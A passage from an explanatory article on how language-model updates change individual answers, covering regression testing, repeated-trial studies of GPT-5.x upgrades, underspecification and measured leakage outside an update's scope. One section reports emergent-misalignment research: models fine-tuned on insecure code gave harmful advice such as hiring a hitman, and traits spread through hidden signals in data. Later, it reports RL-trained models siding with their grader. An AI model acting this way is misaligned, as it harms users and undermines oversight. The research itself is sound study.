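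The same update could improve toxicity detection on one dataset and worsen it on the other. When text-davinci-003 replaced text-davinci-002, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on Civil Comments and fell by 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions. Accuracy moved in the same direction with all four prompts on each dataset.

### The best prompt depends on the version

| Version | Released | Best prompt, Civil Comments | Best prompt, GitHub |
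|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | Detailed (86.1%) | Instruction last (87.4%) |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Detailed (93.8%) | Instruction last (67.2%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | Detailed (91.5%) | Detailed (86.8%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 2023 | Detailed (92.8%) | Instruction last (86.2%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | Examples (82.0%) | Instruction last and examples, tied (79.3%) |

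On Civil Comments, the detailed prompt was the best for four versions in a row, so a developer could reasonably have stopped testing the others. With the fifth version, the detailed prompt's accuracy dropped to 73.3%, almost nine points below the prompt with examples. Some developers had to upgrade, since OpenAI had scheduled text-davinci-003 for withdrawal in January 2024 and the September model was its replacement. Some differences in the table are not meaningful. On the GitHub data for June 2023, for example, the best prompt classified only one more discussion correctly than the detailed one.

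In 11 of 20 cases (ten updates on two datasets), an update helped some prompts and hurt others. One such update was from the March to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI applied automatically for anyone using the general model name. On Civil Comments, it lowered the simple prompt's score by 9.6 points and raised the score of the prompt with examples by about four. Two developers with the same task and data could have drawn opposite conclusions about the update if only one had included examples.

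### Which answers regressed

Ma and colleagues also compared individual answers. Across all the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. This happened to some predictions in 29 of the 33 comparisons where accuracy improved. For example, the first update raised accuracy on Civil Comments with the detailed prompt by 7.7 points, but 1.8% of the answers that had been right, about 15 comments, became wrong. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam changed by less than a point, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

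One might expect regressions mainly on borderline inputs, about which the model was already unsure. Ma and colleagues tested this by sending each input to the model 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word. From the 20 answers they calculated the entropy,

$$E_j=-\sum_i p_{ij}\log p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of answers to input $j$ that gave label $i$. If all 20 answers agree, the entropy is zero. If one differs, it is about 0.2, and an even split gives the maximum of about 0.69.

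Entropy was higher on average for answers that changed, but 63.8% of the regressions were on inputs where it was zero, meaning that the old version had given the same label all 20 times. A team that kept only the inputs with zero entropy would therefore still have kept most of the regressions. Zero entropy doesn't prove that the model was certain, since a model that gives the other label 5% of the time will still produce 20 matching answers about 36% of the time. Consistent answers weren't necessarily more likely to regress, either, because most answers that didn't change may have been consistent too.

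*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* examined this question again using five updates of small open-weight models, whose confidence researchers can read directly. On a broad multiple-choice test, the old model was less confident in an answer that regressed than in one that survived in about 74% to 84% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. On two sets of programming tasks, the figure ranged from 44% to 70%. The old model's confidence therefore helps predict regressions on some tasks but is nearly useless on others.

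In the GitHub data, 90% of the regressions were toxic discussions that the newer version let through, although toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the set. Among the toxic discussions, severe cases made up 54.1% of the total but 66.7% of the regressions, and attacks on someone's code made up 21.6% of the total but 33.3% of the regressions. Only 16 discussions contained attacks on code, so the exact proportions could easily be different in a larger sample. Still, this is direct evidence that changed answers can cluster in one slice of the data, in this case the toxic discussions, where a moderator would least want regressions.

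### Three changes to regression testing

In conventional software, a single failed regression test usually means someone has introduced a bug. Ma and colleagues argued that the same inference doesn't hold for language models, and proposed three changes to regression testing.

The first is to test slices against thresholds, as Zeno allows. If about one answer in ten regresses with each update, a team that tests every stored answer separately will see failures every time, but a team that tests only overall accuracy can miss a loss on severe abuse. The slice has to be large enough for the threshold to make sense. With 16 discussions, one changed answer moves accuracy by more than six points, so a five-point limit on the drop would amount to testing single answers again. With 400 discussions, the test would fail only after a net loss of more than 20 correct answers. Someone also has to label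 the inputs. Ma and colleagues could find these slices only because an earlier study had recorded what each toxic discussion was about.

The second change is to keep versions of prompts together with versions of models. A claim such as "the detailed prompt works best" is incomplete without the name of the model, and a test result is hard to interpret later without a record of the prompt that produced it. Old prompts are also worth keeping. On Civil Comments, the prompt with examples trailed the detailed one on four successive model versions, and a team that had deleted it would have had to write it again for the fifth.

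The third is to allow for non-determinism, even at a temperature of zero. Ma and colleagues suggested statistical tests that need few repetitions but did not develop any. Chen and colleagues had already used a simple check, which was to run each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion polls. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% changed, so randomness could not account for most of the difference.

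Such a check would have helped in a case from *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause, but an unchanged model that sometimes writes faulty functions could have produced the same result.

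Later studies have found the same pattern in newer models. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that some Claude versions added explanations when the prompt asked for only code, much as GPT-4 had added formatting marks in 2023. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave different models the same two prompts for grading how well a passage answers a search query. On one dataset, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% for the prompt that asked for a grade directly, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% for the prompt that had the model first check the passage against a list of questions.

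## From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6: how many individual findings survive an upgrade

The measurements of 2022 and 2023 mostly compared one answer from the old version with one from the new, so some of the changes could have been due to chance. Xu and Wu reduced this problem in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) by asking every model each question 50 times. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released broadly on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The three possible upgrades are from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol.

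The 900 test items came from three public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 hard olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench with instructions that a program can check. When switching models, Xu and Wu changed only the model name. They collected 135,000 answers between 30 July and 13 August 2026.

Each item in effect tests one very narrow finding, such as "GPT-5.5 nearly always gets this problem right". The share of items that changed is therefore an estimate of the proportion of such findings that an upgrade makes false.

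### Deciding whether an item has changed

If GPT-5.5 got a hypothetical IFBench prompt right 45 times out of 50 and Sol 30 times out of 50, the pass rate would have fallen from 90% to 60%.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. Between them, the two versions gave 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. If the version made no difference, the probability that exactly 5 of the wrong answers would come from GPT-5.5 is

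$$\frac{\binom{50}{5}\binom{50}{20}}{\binom{100}{25}}\approx 0.0004.$$

Adding the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven, in either direction, gives $p\approx 0.001$.

That is strong evidence for one item, but IFBench has 300. Even if nothing had changed, a cut-off of 5% could flag up to 15 of them. Xu and Wu used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged items on average. It ranks the items from the smallest $p$ to the largest and compares the $p$ at rank $r$ of $m$ with a limit of $0.05\,r/m$. It then flags every item up to the last one whose $p$ is within its limit. If the invented prompt ranks 40th of 300, its limit is 0.0067 and it is flagged.

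An item must also shift by at least 20 points. The invented prompt fell by 30, so it counts as reliably regressed.

The other items are practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within 20 points of zero, and inconclusive if it doesn't. For a drop from 45 right answers to 43, the interval runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 9, so the item is practically equivalent. For a drop from 45 to 38, it runs from a loss of 28 points to no loss, so the item is inconclusive.

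The label "equivalent" is too loose for some of these items. A prompt that went from 50 right answers out of 50 to 46 would count as equivalent, even though a mistake that never happened before now happens about one time in twelve.

Finally, Xu and Wu tested how often their procedure would find changes by chance. They pooled the 100 answers to each item, labelled 50 at random as old and 50 as new, and repeated every step. Any change found in the shuffled data was a false alarm. They did this 1,000 times, and in every comparison at least 95% of the shuffles produced no false alarms. But shuffling can't reveal a temporary problem with OpenAI's service. Xu and Wu collected all of one model's answers before starting on the next, so a problem during one of those periods would look like a difference between models.

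### Gains and losses in every comparison

The table gives the change in average score in points, and the other columns as percentages of items.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 77.0 | 9.8 |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
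| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 55.7 | 24.7 |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 80.4 | 7.6 |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 57.0 | 23.0 |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 7.6 |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 54.3 | 21.7 |

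All nine comparisons contain both reliable gains and reliable losses. Depending on the comparison, 12% to 24% of items changed reliably and 54% to 80% were practically equivalent. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the IFBench average rose, but results got reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts and better on 34.

Average scores were much steadier than results on individual items. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sol scored 62.8%, 64.6% and 60.7% on IFBench, so the belief that the model gets a little over 60% of these prompts right would have stayed true through both upgrades, even though each upgrade reliably changed about a fifth of the individual results. Scores on subsets of a benchmark were less steady than overall averages but steadier than individual results. With GPT-5.5, the score on the 57 medical questions in SuperGPQA fell by 3.2 points, although the overall score rose. With Sol, the medical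 score rose by 6.2 points.

Results on 24 of the 100 olympiad problems changed reliably between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but only 15 differ reliably between GPT-5.4 and Sol. So on at least nine of the 24, Sol's result is too close to GPT-5.4's to count as a reliable change. A team that skipped GPT-5.5 would have had fewer findings about these problems to revise than a team that upgraded twice.

### A loss that depends on who reads the output

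IFBench has two official scoring methods. Strict scoring checks the response as it stands, and loose scoring checks it again after tidying up certain surface formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 under loose scoring.

Out of 15,000 responses from each model, the number that failed on format alone rose from 771 for GPT-5.5 to 1,352 for Sol, while the number that were wrong for other reasons hardly changed, from 4,528 to 4,534. A person reading Sol's responses might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often, as happened with GPT-4's formatting marks in 2023. Gains and losses may still cancel out in the loose average, so it doesn't show that Sol followed each instruction as often as GPT-5.5 did.

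Response length changed too. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. On IFBench, the median request used 13% more tokens with Sol than with GPT-5.5, but token use at the 95th percentile rose by 68%. A customer who estimated the new costs from typical requests would have badly underestimated the cost of the longest ones. OpenAI may have had a similar problem. Xu and Wu cite a public statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI that the team had focused on average and median usage before the launch and missed cases where usage was much higher.

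### Benchmarks chosen for room to change

A question that every model always gets right is little use for studying an upgrade, so Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks. They ran each model ten times on 30 items from each benchmark and counted the items that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. In each of three categories, they picked the benchmark with the highest share of such items: SuperGPQA (43%), IFBench (57%) and Omni-MATH (70%). MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of knowledge questions, had 7%.

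This selection makes the rates of change higher than they would be on easier material. On SuperGPQA, the number of items that changed reliably was about a third of the number that had room to change. If the same ratio held for MMLU-Pro, roughly 2% of its items would change, though this is a rough guess because it rests on two questions out of 30. But many applications are probably closer to MMLU-Pro than to olympiad mathematics, because their owners will have avoided tasks that the old model often got wrong.

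Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports a test on more ordinary work. Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, had models attempt 711 business tasks, such as issuing refunds and handling support tickets, five times each. A run succeeded only if it left the database in exactly the right state. At the same reasoning setting, Sol succeeded in 62.0% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 65.7%.

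Toloka made four such comparisons, using Sol and the mid-range Terra version of GPT-5.6 at two settings each. In 123 of the 2,844 task comparisons (4.3%), a task went from at least four successes in five runs to at most one, and in 30 (1.1%) the reverse happened. Both rates are lower than in the benchmark study, partly because the criterion is stricter.

The most common fault was doing too much, such as opening a duplicate ticket after completing the task correctly. In one case, a GPT-5.6 model correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then issued $697. Users who had learned to check whether GPT-5.5 found the right information would have caught few of GPT-5.6's errors that way, because it seldom failed at that stage. Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and says it can't rule out hidden changes to OpenAI's service in between.

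### What a single answer misses

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had already repeated questions on smaller models. The study put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to two pairs of open-weight models, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but 21% and 28% of the questions changed reliably. The measure was the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error:

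$$\mathrm{RCI}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the standard error of the difference. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable.

These percentages are probably too high. Cacioli used one value of $S_{\text{diff}}$ for all questions in a pair, and it was small enough that a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as a change. If both versions had exactly a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of ten would still differ by two or more about half the time. On more than half of the questions, both versions were always right or always wrong, which limits the number of false alarms, but the changes on the other questions must include some. In Cacioli's own check with shuffled labels, the losses in the Qwen pair were indistinguishable from chance.

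For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared these results with a single answer from each version. This comparison missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). The single answers differed on 329 questions, but 83 of those (25%) had not changed reliably. Cacioli's abstract describes these 83 as a quarter of the unchanged questions, but they are only about 5% of the unchanged questions.

The GPT results are similar under the stricter classification. Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. Their nine comparisons contain 457 reliable changes. The single answers moved in the same direction in 207 cases, stayed the same in 232 and moved in the opposite direction in 18. A tester who asked each question once would have missed about half of the reliable changes. The tester would also have seen 396 differences, of which only 207 matched a reliable change, although some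 of the others may reflect real changes too small to confirm.

Most users won't pay for fifty trials per question. Cacioli recommends at least three as a cheap improvement. Three trials help when averaging over many questions but are too few to judge a single question. Even a switch from always right to always wrong gives $p=0.1$ in Fisher's test with three trials per version, compared with $p\approx 0.008$ with five.

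### Attempts to predict which items regress

Testers would need far fewer repeated trials if they knew which findings to recheck. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* looked for warning signs other than the old model's confidence, including the new model's confidence and how far the update had shifted the probability of a given answer. The new model's confidence worked best on MMLU-Pro. When an answer that regressed was compared with one that survived, the new model was less confident in the regressed answer 82% to 85% of the time. Measures that compare the two versions helped more often on difficult mathematics and programming, but no measure was best everywhere, and combining several seldom improved on the best one.

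The 82% to 85% figure also depends on the tester knowing which questions the old version got right. Without that knowledge, it falls to between 59% and 63%, probably because low confidence also marks hard questions that the old version got wrong, and those can't regress.

The study then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in one of three tests, by 1.8 points, or three programming problems out of 164. In the other two, the regressions it avoided did not outweigh the correct new answers it gave up. People who use a black-box system usually can't do this, because the risk measures require the model's internal probabilities. The fallback also works only while the old version is available.

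*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) ranks slices instead of single items, without looking inside the model. The tool runs a few tests from each slice on the new version, compares the results and logged steps with those of the old version, and puts the slices most likely to have got worse at the top. This consistently beat testing the slices in random order. That is a weak baseline, since the trial runs already provide some information about each slice, but the ranking could help a team with a small budget decide where to test further.

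In the experiments, a model had to repair 500 software faults. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5, a change to a more powerful line of models rather than an ordinary update, raised the share of repaired faults from 71.4% to 76.8% but made results worse on 7 of 52 slices. Muse and colleagues kept a smaller model fixed and revised its prompt, mainly by adding rules for submitting finished work. This did more harm, lowering the share from 56.4% to 50.6% and making results worse on 28 of 52 slices. Each slice held about ten faults, and one extra failure counted as worse, so chance probably explains some of these losses.

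### How much to expect to carry over

The share of findings that fail varies widely between updates. Yu and colleagues studied models that grade search results and counted the judgements that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. When the prompt asked for a grade directly, the share was 2.3% after Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 28.0% after GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini.

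The study describes these figures as shares of the old version's correct judgements, but they only make sense as shares of all judgements. GPT-4o mini was right about 58% of the time and GPT-5 mini about 37%, a drop of 21 points. Losing 28% of the correct judgements would have lowered accuracy by only 16 points. GPT-5 mini therefore erred on nearly half of the judgements its predecessor got right, while Gemini 3.8 Flash erred on about one in twenty.

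So some of what people know about a system remains true after an update. Even on benchmarks chosen for their room to change, most of the GPT results stayed about the same. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, offer weaker evidence of continuity. They gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families and measured how similar the responses were. For 21 models, the most similar other model came from the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. But for the other 11, the closest match came from a different family, and models whose responses are similar in wording and content don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

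The claim that every finding loses its warrant holds up better, though these rates weaken it a little. If about 7% of narrow findings fail in a typical upgrade, someone who relies on an old finding has a reason to expect it to hold. But it is hard to know whether a given upgrade is typical. Suppose the clerk at the furniture shop has 40 findings about what her model gets right. About two would fail at the rate for the Gemini update, and about 19 at the rate for the GPT mini update.

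She could tell these two situations apart by retesting ten findings chosen at random, with enough trials to settle each one. If two of the 40 had failed, all ten would pass about 56% of the time. If 19 had failed, all ten would pass less than once in 2,000 times. Ten passes would therefore rule out failure on that scale, but would not show that the other 30 findings still hold. Even if nine of the 40 had failed, all ten would pass about one time in 20.

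## Why training on a narrow topic changes answers on other topics

Suppose the clerk's provider announces that it has trained the model further on medical questions. She now has reason to recheck her findings about delivery dates as well as anything to do with health. Training a language model on one topic changes weights that it also uses for other topics, and the training examples don't specify how it should answer questions on those topics.

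### How one training example affects another input

Training measures the model's error on an example as a number called the loss, $L$, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If $x$ is the training example, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ is the size of the step, the new weights are $\theta-\eta\nabla L(x)$. The loss on some other input $x'$ then changes by approximately

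$$-\eta\,\nabla L(x')\cdot\nabla L(x).$$

Each gradient, $\nabla L$, lists how sensitive the loss on that input is to each weight. Training on $x$ improves the answer to $x'$ if both losses depend on the same weights in the same direction, and worsens it if they depend on those weights in opposite directions. The effect is zero only if the two inputs share no weights that matter or the effects cancel exactly, and nothing in ordinary training ensures either condition. A medical question and a news question may have no words in common, but the model uses many of the same weights to read the instructions and choose between options A and D.

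*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading, even on the first few words of random text. The researchers measured the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning. When they added this difference to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

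### Many models fit the same data

Training on one topic can change answers on others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Training doesn't prevent these changes because models that fit the training examples equally well can still give different answers elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a model on British dates, but every example happens to have a day above 12, such as 25/08. One possible model always reads the day first. Another reads the month first unless that is impossible. Both get every training example right, and every test example too if the test dates come from the same source, but the first reads 05/08 as 5 August and the second reads it as 8 May.

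D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data of the same kind as the training data. These models can still behave very differently on other data. In one example, the researchers trained several models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The models performed about equally well on ordinary test images but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

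An update replaces one of these equally good models with another. The provider's test scores may stay the same or improve, but they can't show how the new model behaves on inputs unlike the test data.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of a narrow update with broad effects came in 2025, when researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and several later ones. The training data was 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. When asked what to do about a disappointing husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, it gave harmful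 answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

In their control experiments, training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour. Neither did training on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, such as for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind it matters.

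The insecure-code models mostly continued to refuse openly harmful requests, so a familiar refusal test could have missed the change. Harmful answers became more frequent when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as Python code, and this revealed the problem in some models that had seemed unaffected. Whether a tester detected the update's side effects could therefore depend on the format the prompt asked for.

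Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already in the model, the model learns the intent implied by the data, or the cause lies in the training process itself. The evidence for a common internal mechanism is fairly good. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fine-tuned on different harmful subjects converged on a shared representation of general misalignment. This representation fitted the training data with lower loss than a narrower solution did. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads (components that pass information between words) most associated with misalignment in each of several models. Three of the top five locations recurred in every model, though heads in the same location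 don't necessarily do the same job.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run, hoping to find a model that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned on other topics. They found no strong example. Underspecification allows such a model to exist, but ordinary training may seldom produce it. The researchers also found that the model's activations before fine-tuning could predict some of the alignment scores afterwards, so the side effects depend on the original model as well as the new data.

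The percentages in this research are less certain than the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the rate for identical answers changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that a high rate may partly reflect a general loss of capability.

### How traits spread in training

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any trait those responses share also becomes more likely, whether or not the developer meant to reward it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many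 tasks, such as aiming at whatever the grader rewards. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same prediction.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run sided more with their grader than earlier versions did. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

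Desirable traits can also spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models improved on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks, compared with a model trained with the same amount of computing, and the gains extended beyond the areas used in training. A user who knows that a model overstates its certainty about legal questions might therefore find that it no longer does so after an update that trained it on health questions.

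Sometimes the subject of the training data doesn't help predict how training will change a model's behaviour. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

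### Measuring changes outside a declared scope

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how much ordinary updates change answers they were not supposed to affect. Before training, the developer declares a scope, the set of inputs on which the update is supposed to act. *Leakage* is the share of inputs outside that scope on which the answer changes. It counts any changed answer, including improvements, so it can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

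The developer has to fix the scope in advance by publishing a digital fingerprint of its description. Otherwise the developer could wait to see which answers changed and declare those inputs as the scope, which would bring leakage to zero. Declaring all inputs as the scope would also bring leakage to zero, so the developer has to report the size of the scope with any leakage figure.

If the scope contains a share $m$ of all inputs, the overall disagreement rate $\phi$ breaks down into changes inside and outside it:

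$$\phi=m\,\lambda_{\text{in}}+(1-m)\,\lambda,$$

where $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers that changed inside the scope and $\lambda$ is the leakage. A limit on $\phi$ would be the wrong test, since a useful update is meant to change answers. In one medical update, the changes inside the scope alone came to 4.1% of all answers, so a 2% limit on total disagreement would have rejected the update even if it had leaked nothing.

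Usama and Qadir tested models from the open-weight Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 34,136 multiple-choice queries from eleven domains, including medicine, law, news and common sense. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's decision.

Most of the updates used LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small number of additional ones. The additional weights act on every input, so an update can change answers outside its topic even though the original weights are frozen. One update trained the model on 2,000 medical questions and another on 2,000 legal ones. A third, the relabelling update, used 2,000 news articles to teach the model a company rule for classifying science and technology news as business.

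| Model | Update | Changed inside scope | Leakage | Share of all changes inside scope | Accuracy outside scope (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 |
| Qwen 7B | Legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Relabelling | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 |
| Llama 8B | Medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 |
| Llama 8B | Legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 |
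| Llama 8B | Relabelling | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 |

Randomness explains little of this. Running the unchanged models again with the queries grouped differently altered less than 1% of answers.

Across these updates and repeat runs, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were inside the declared scope. That range depends partly on the mix of queries, 18.4% of which were medical here. In a hospital where 90% of queries were medical, about 95% of the changes from the same Qwen update would be inside the scope, but the update would still change 9.9% of the answers to other questions. That leakage rate is therefore the better figure for judging whether a finding about another topic still holds.

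In the Qwen medical update, 9.9% of answers to non-medical questions changed, while accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points. Of all non-medical answers, about 4.4% went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong and 2.2% from one wrong option to another.

Fine-tunes from other developers had similar effects. Usama and Qadir tested ten public fine-tunes of the same Qwen and Llama models. These changed between 6% and 14% of answers, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One that adapted Llama to Russian changed 14.1% of its answers to questions in English. The relabelling update also changed about 14% to 15% of answers on other topics in the larger, 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

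### Rules that the developer did not intend

The relabelling update is an example of underspecification. In the news data, the options always appeared in the same order, with business as C and science and technology as D. The 2,000 examples therefore fitted two rules equally well: file science news under business, or answer C instead of D. More than 80% of the changed answers outside the update's scope had moved to C, and none to D. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the model still learned the intended rule, the damage to accuracy disappeared, and leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% for Llama.

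Another update was meant to replace 400 facts with invented ones, so the training target was always an option that the old model considered false. Qwen learned to avoid the answer it would previously have given, on every topic. Leakage reached 98.1%, and accuracy outside the update's scope fell to 7.6%, far below the 28.6% expected from random guessing. Adding 400 true facts to the training data lowered leakage to 12.1%. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the unintended rule is easy to identify.

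Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related problem in agents trained on one task after another. They tested over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. The position of the right answer in a list may be one such feature.

### Which answers move

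A description of the update's topic was almost useless for predicting which answers would change outside it. Usama and Qadir had a language model rate how well each query matched the declared scope. When they paired an answer that changed with one that didn't, the changed one had the higher rating only 43% to 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Similarity to the training examples was no better a predictor. The clerk would therefore learn very little from release notes about which of her findings to recheck.

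The old model's margin, the gap between its two highest-scoring options, was a much better predictor of which answers would change. For the medical and legal updates, ranking by margin was right 86% to 91% of the time. If an update shifts each option's score by at most $\delta$, it can only change decisions whose margin was no more than $2\delta$, so near-ties change first. Margin did much worse for the relabelling update (64%), because a newly learned rule can overturn confident answers too. A short trial run of the update was usually a better guide, including for relabelling. Both methods need access to the model's internals or its training, which the clerk doesn't have.

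Usama and Qadir also measured how far each update had shifted the probabilities of the options, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})=\sum_i p_{\text{old}}(i)\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(i)}{p_{\text{new}}(i)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. An answer can change only if the divergence on that input is at least $g^2/2$, where $g$ is the gap between the old model's top two probabilities. Changing the answer therefore requires a divergence of at least 0.02 if those probabilities were 60–40, and at least 0.4 if they were 95–5.

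Across 256 trained variants, average divergence outside the scope had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage. A strong correlation is unsurprising, because both measure how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is still useful because a developer can estimate divergence during training and try to reduce it.

### Training the new model to match the old one

The usual precautions did not reduce leakage enough without losing much of the intended change. Training more gently left Qwen's medical update with 4.2% leakage, but its medical gain fell from 2.2 points to 0.6. Penalising divergence from the old model on the training examples reduced leakage only when the penalty was strong enough to remove nearly all of the relabelling. This is expected, because the new model is supposed to differ on those examples.

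Usama and Qadir instead used a method they call anchoring. Alongside the training examples, the model receives ordinary queries from before the update, and training penalises it for diverging from the old model's decisions on them:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{loss on the new task}+\beta\times\text{average KL on the ordinary queries}.$$

A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on matching the old model. The queries don't need correct answers, because the old model's probabilities are the target. Earlier researchers used similar penalties to keep retrained models compatible with their predecessors. The table gives results for $\beta=1$. For the medical and legal updates, the intended effect is the gain in accuracy, and for the relabelling update, it is the increase in the share of science articles filed under business.

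| Model | Update | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored | Intended effect, ordinary (points) | Intended effect, anchored (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 | +6.9 |
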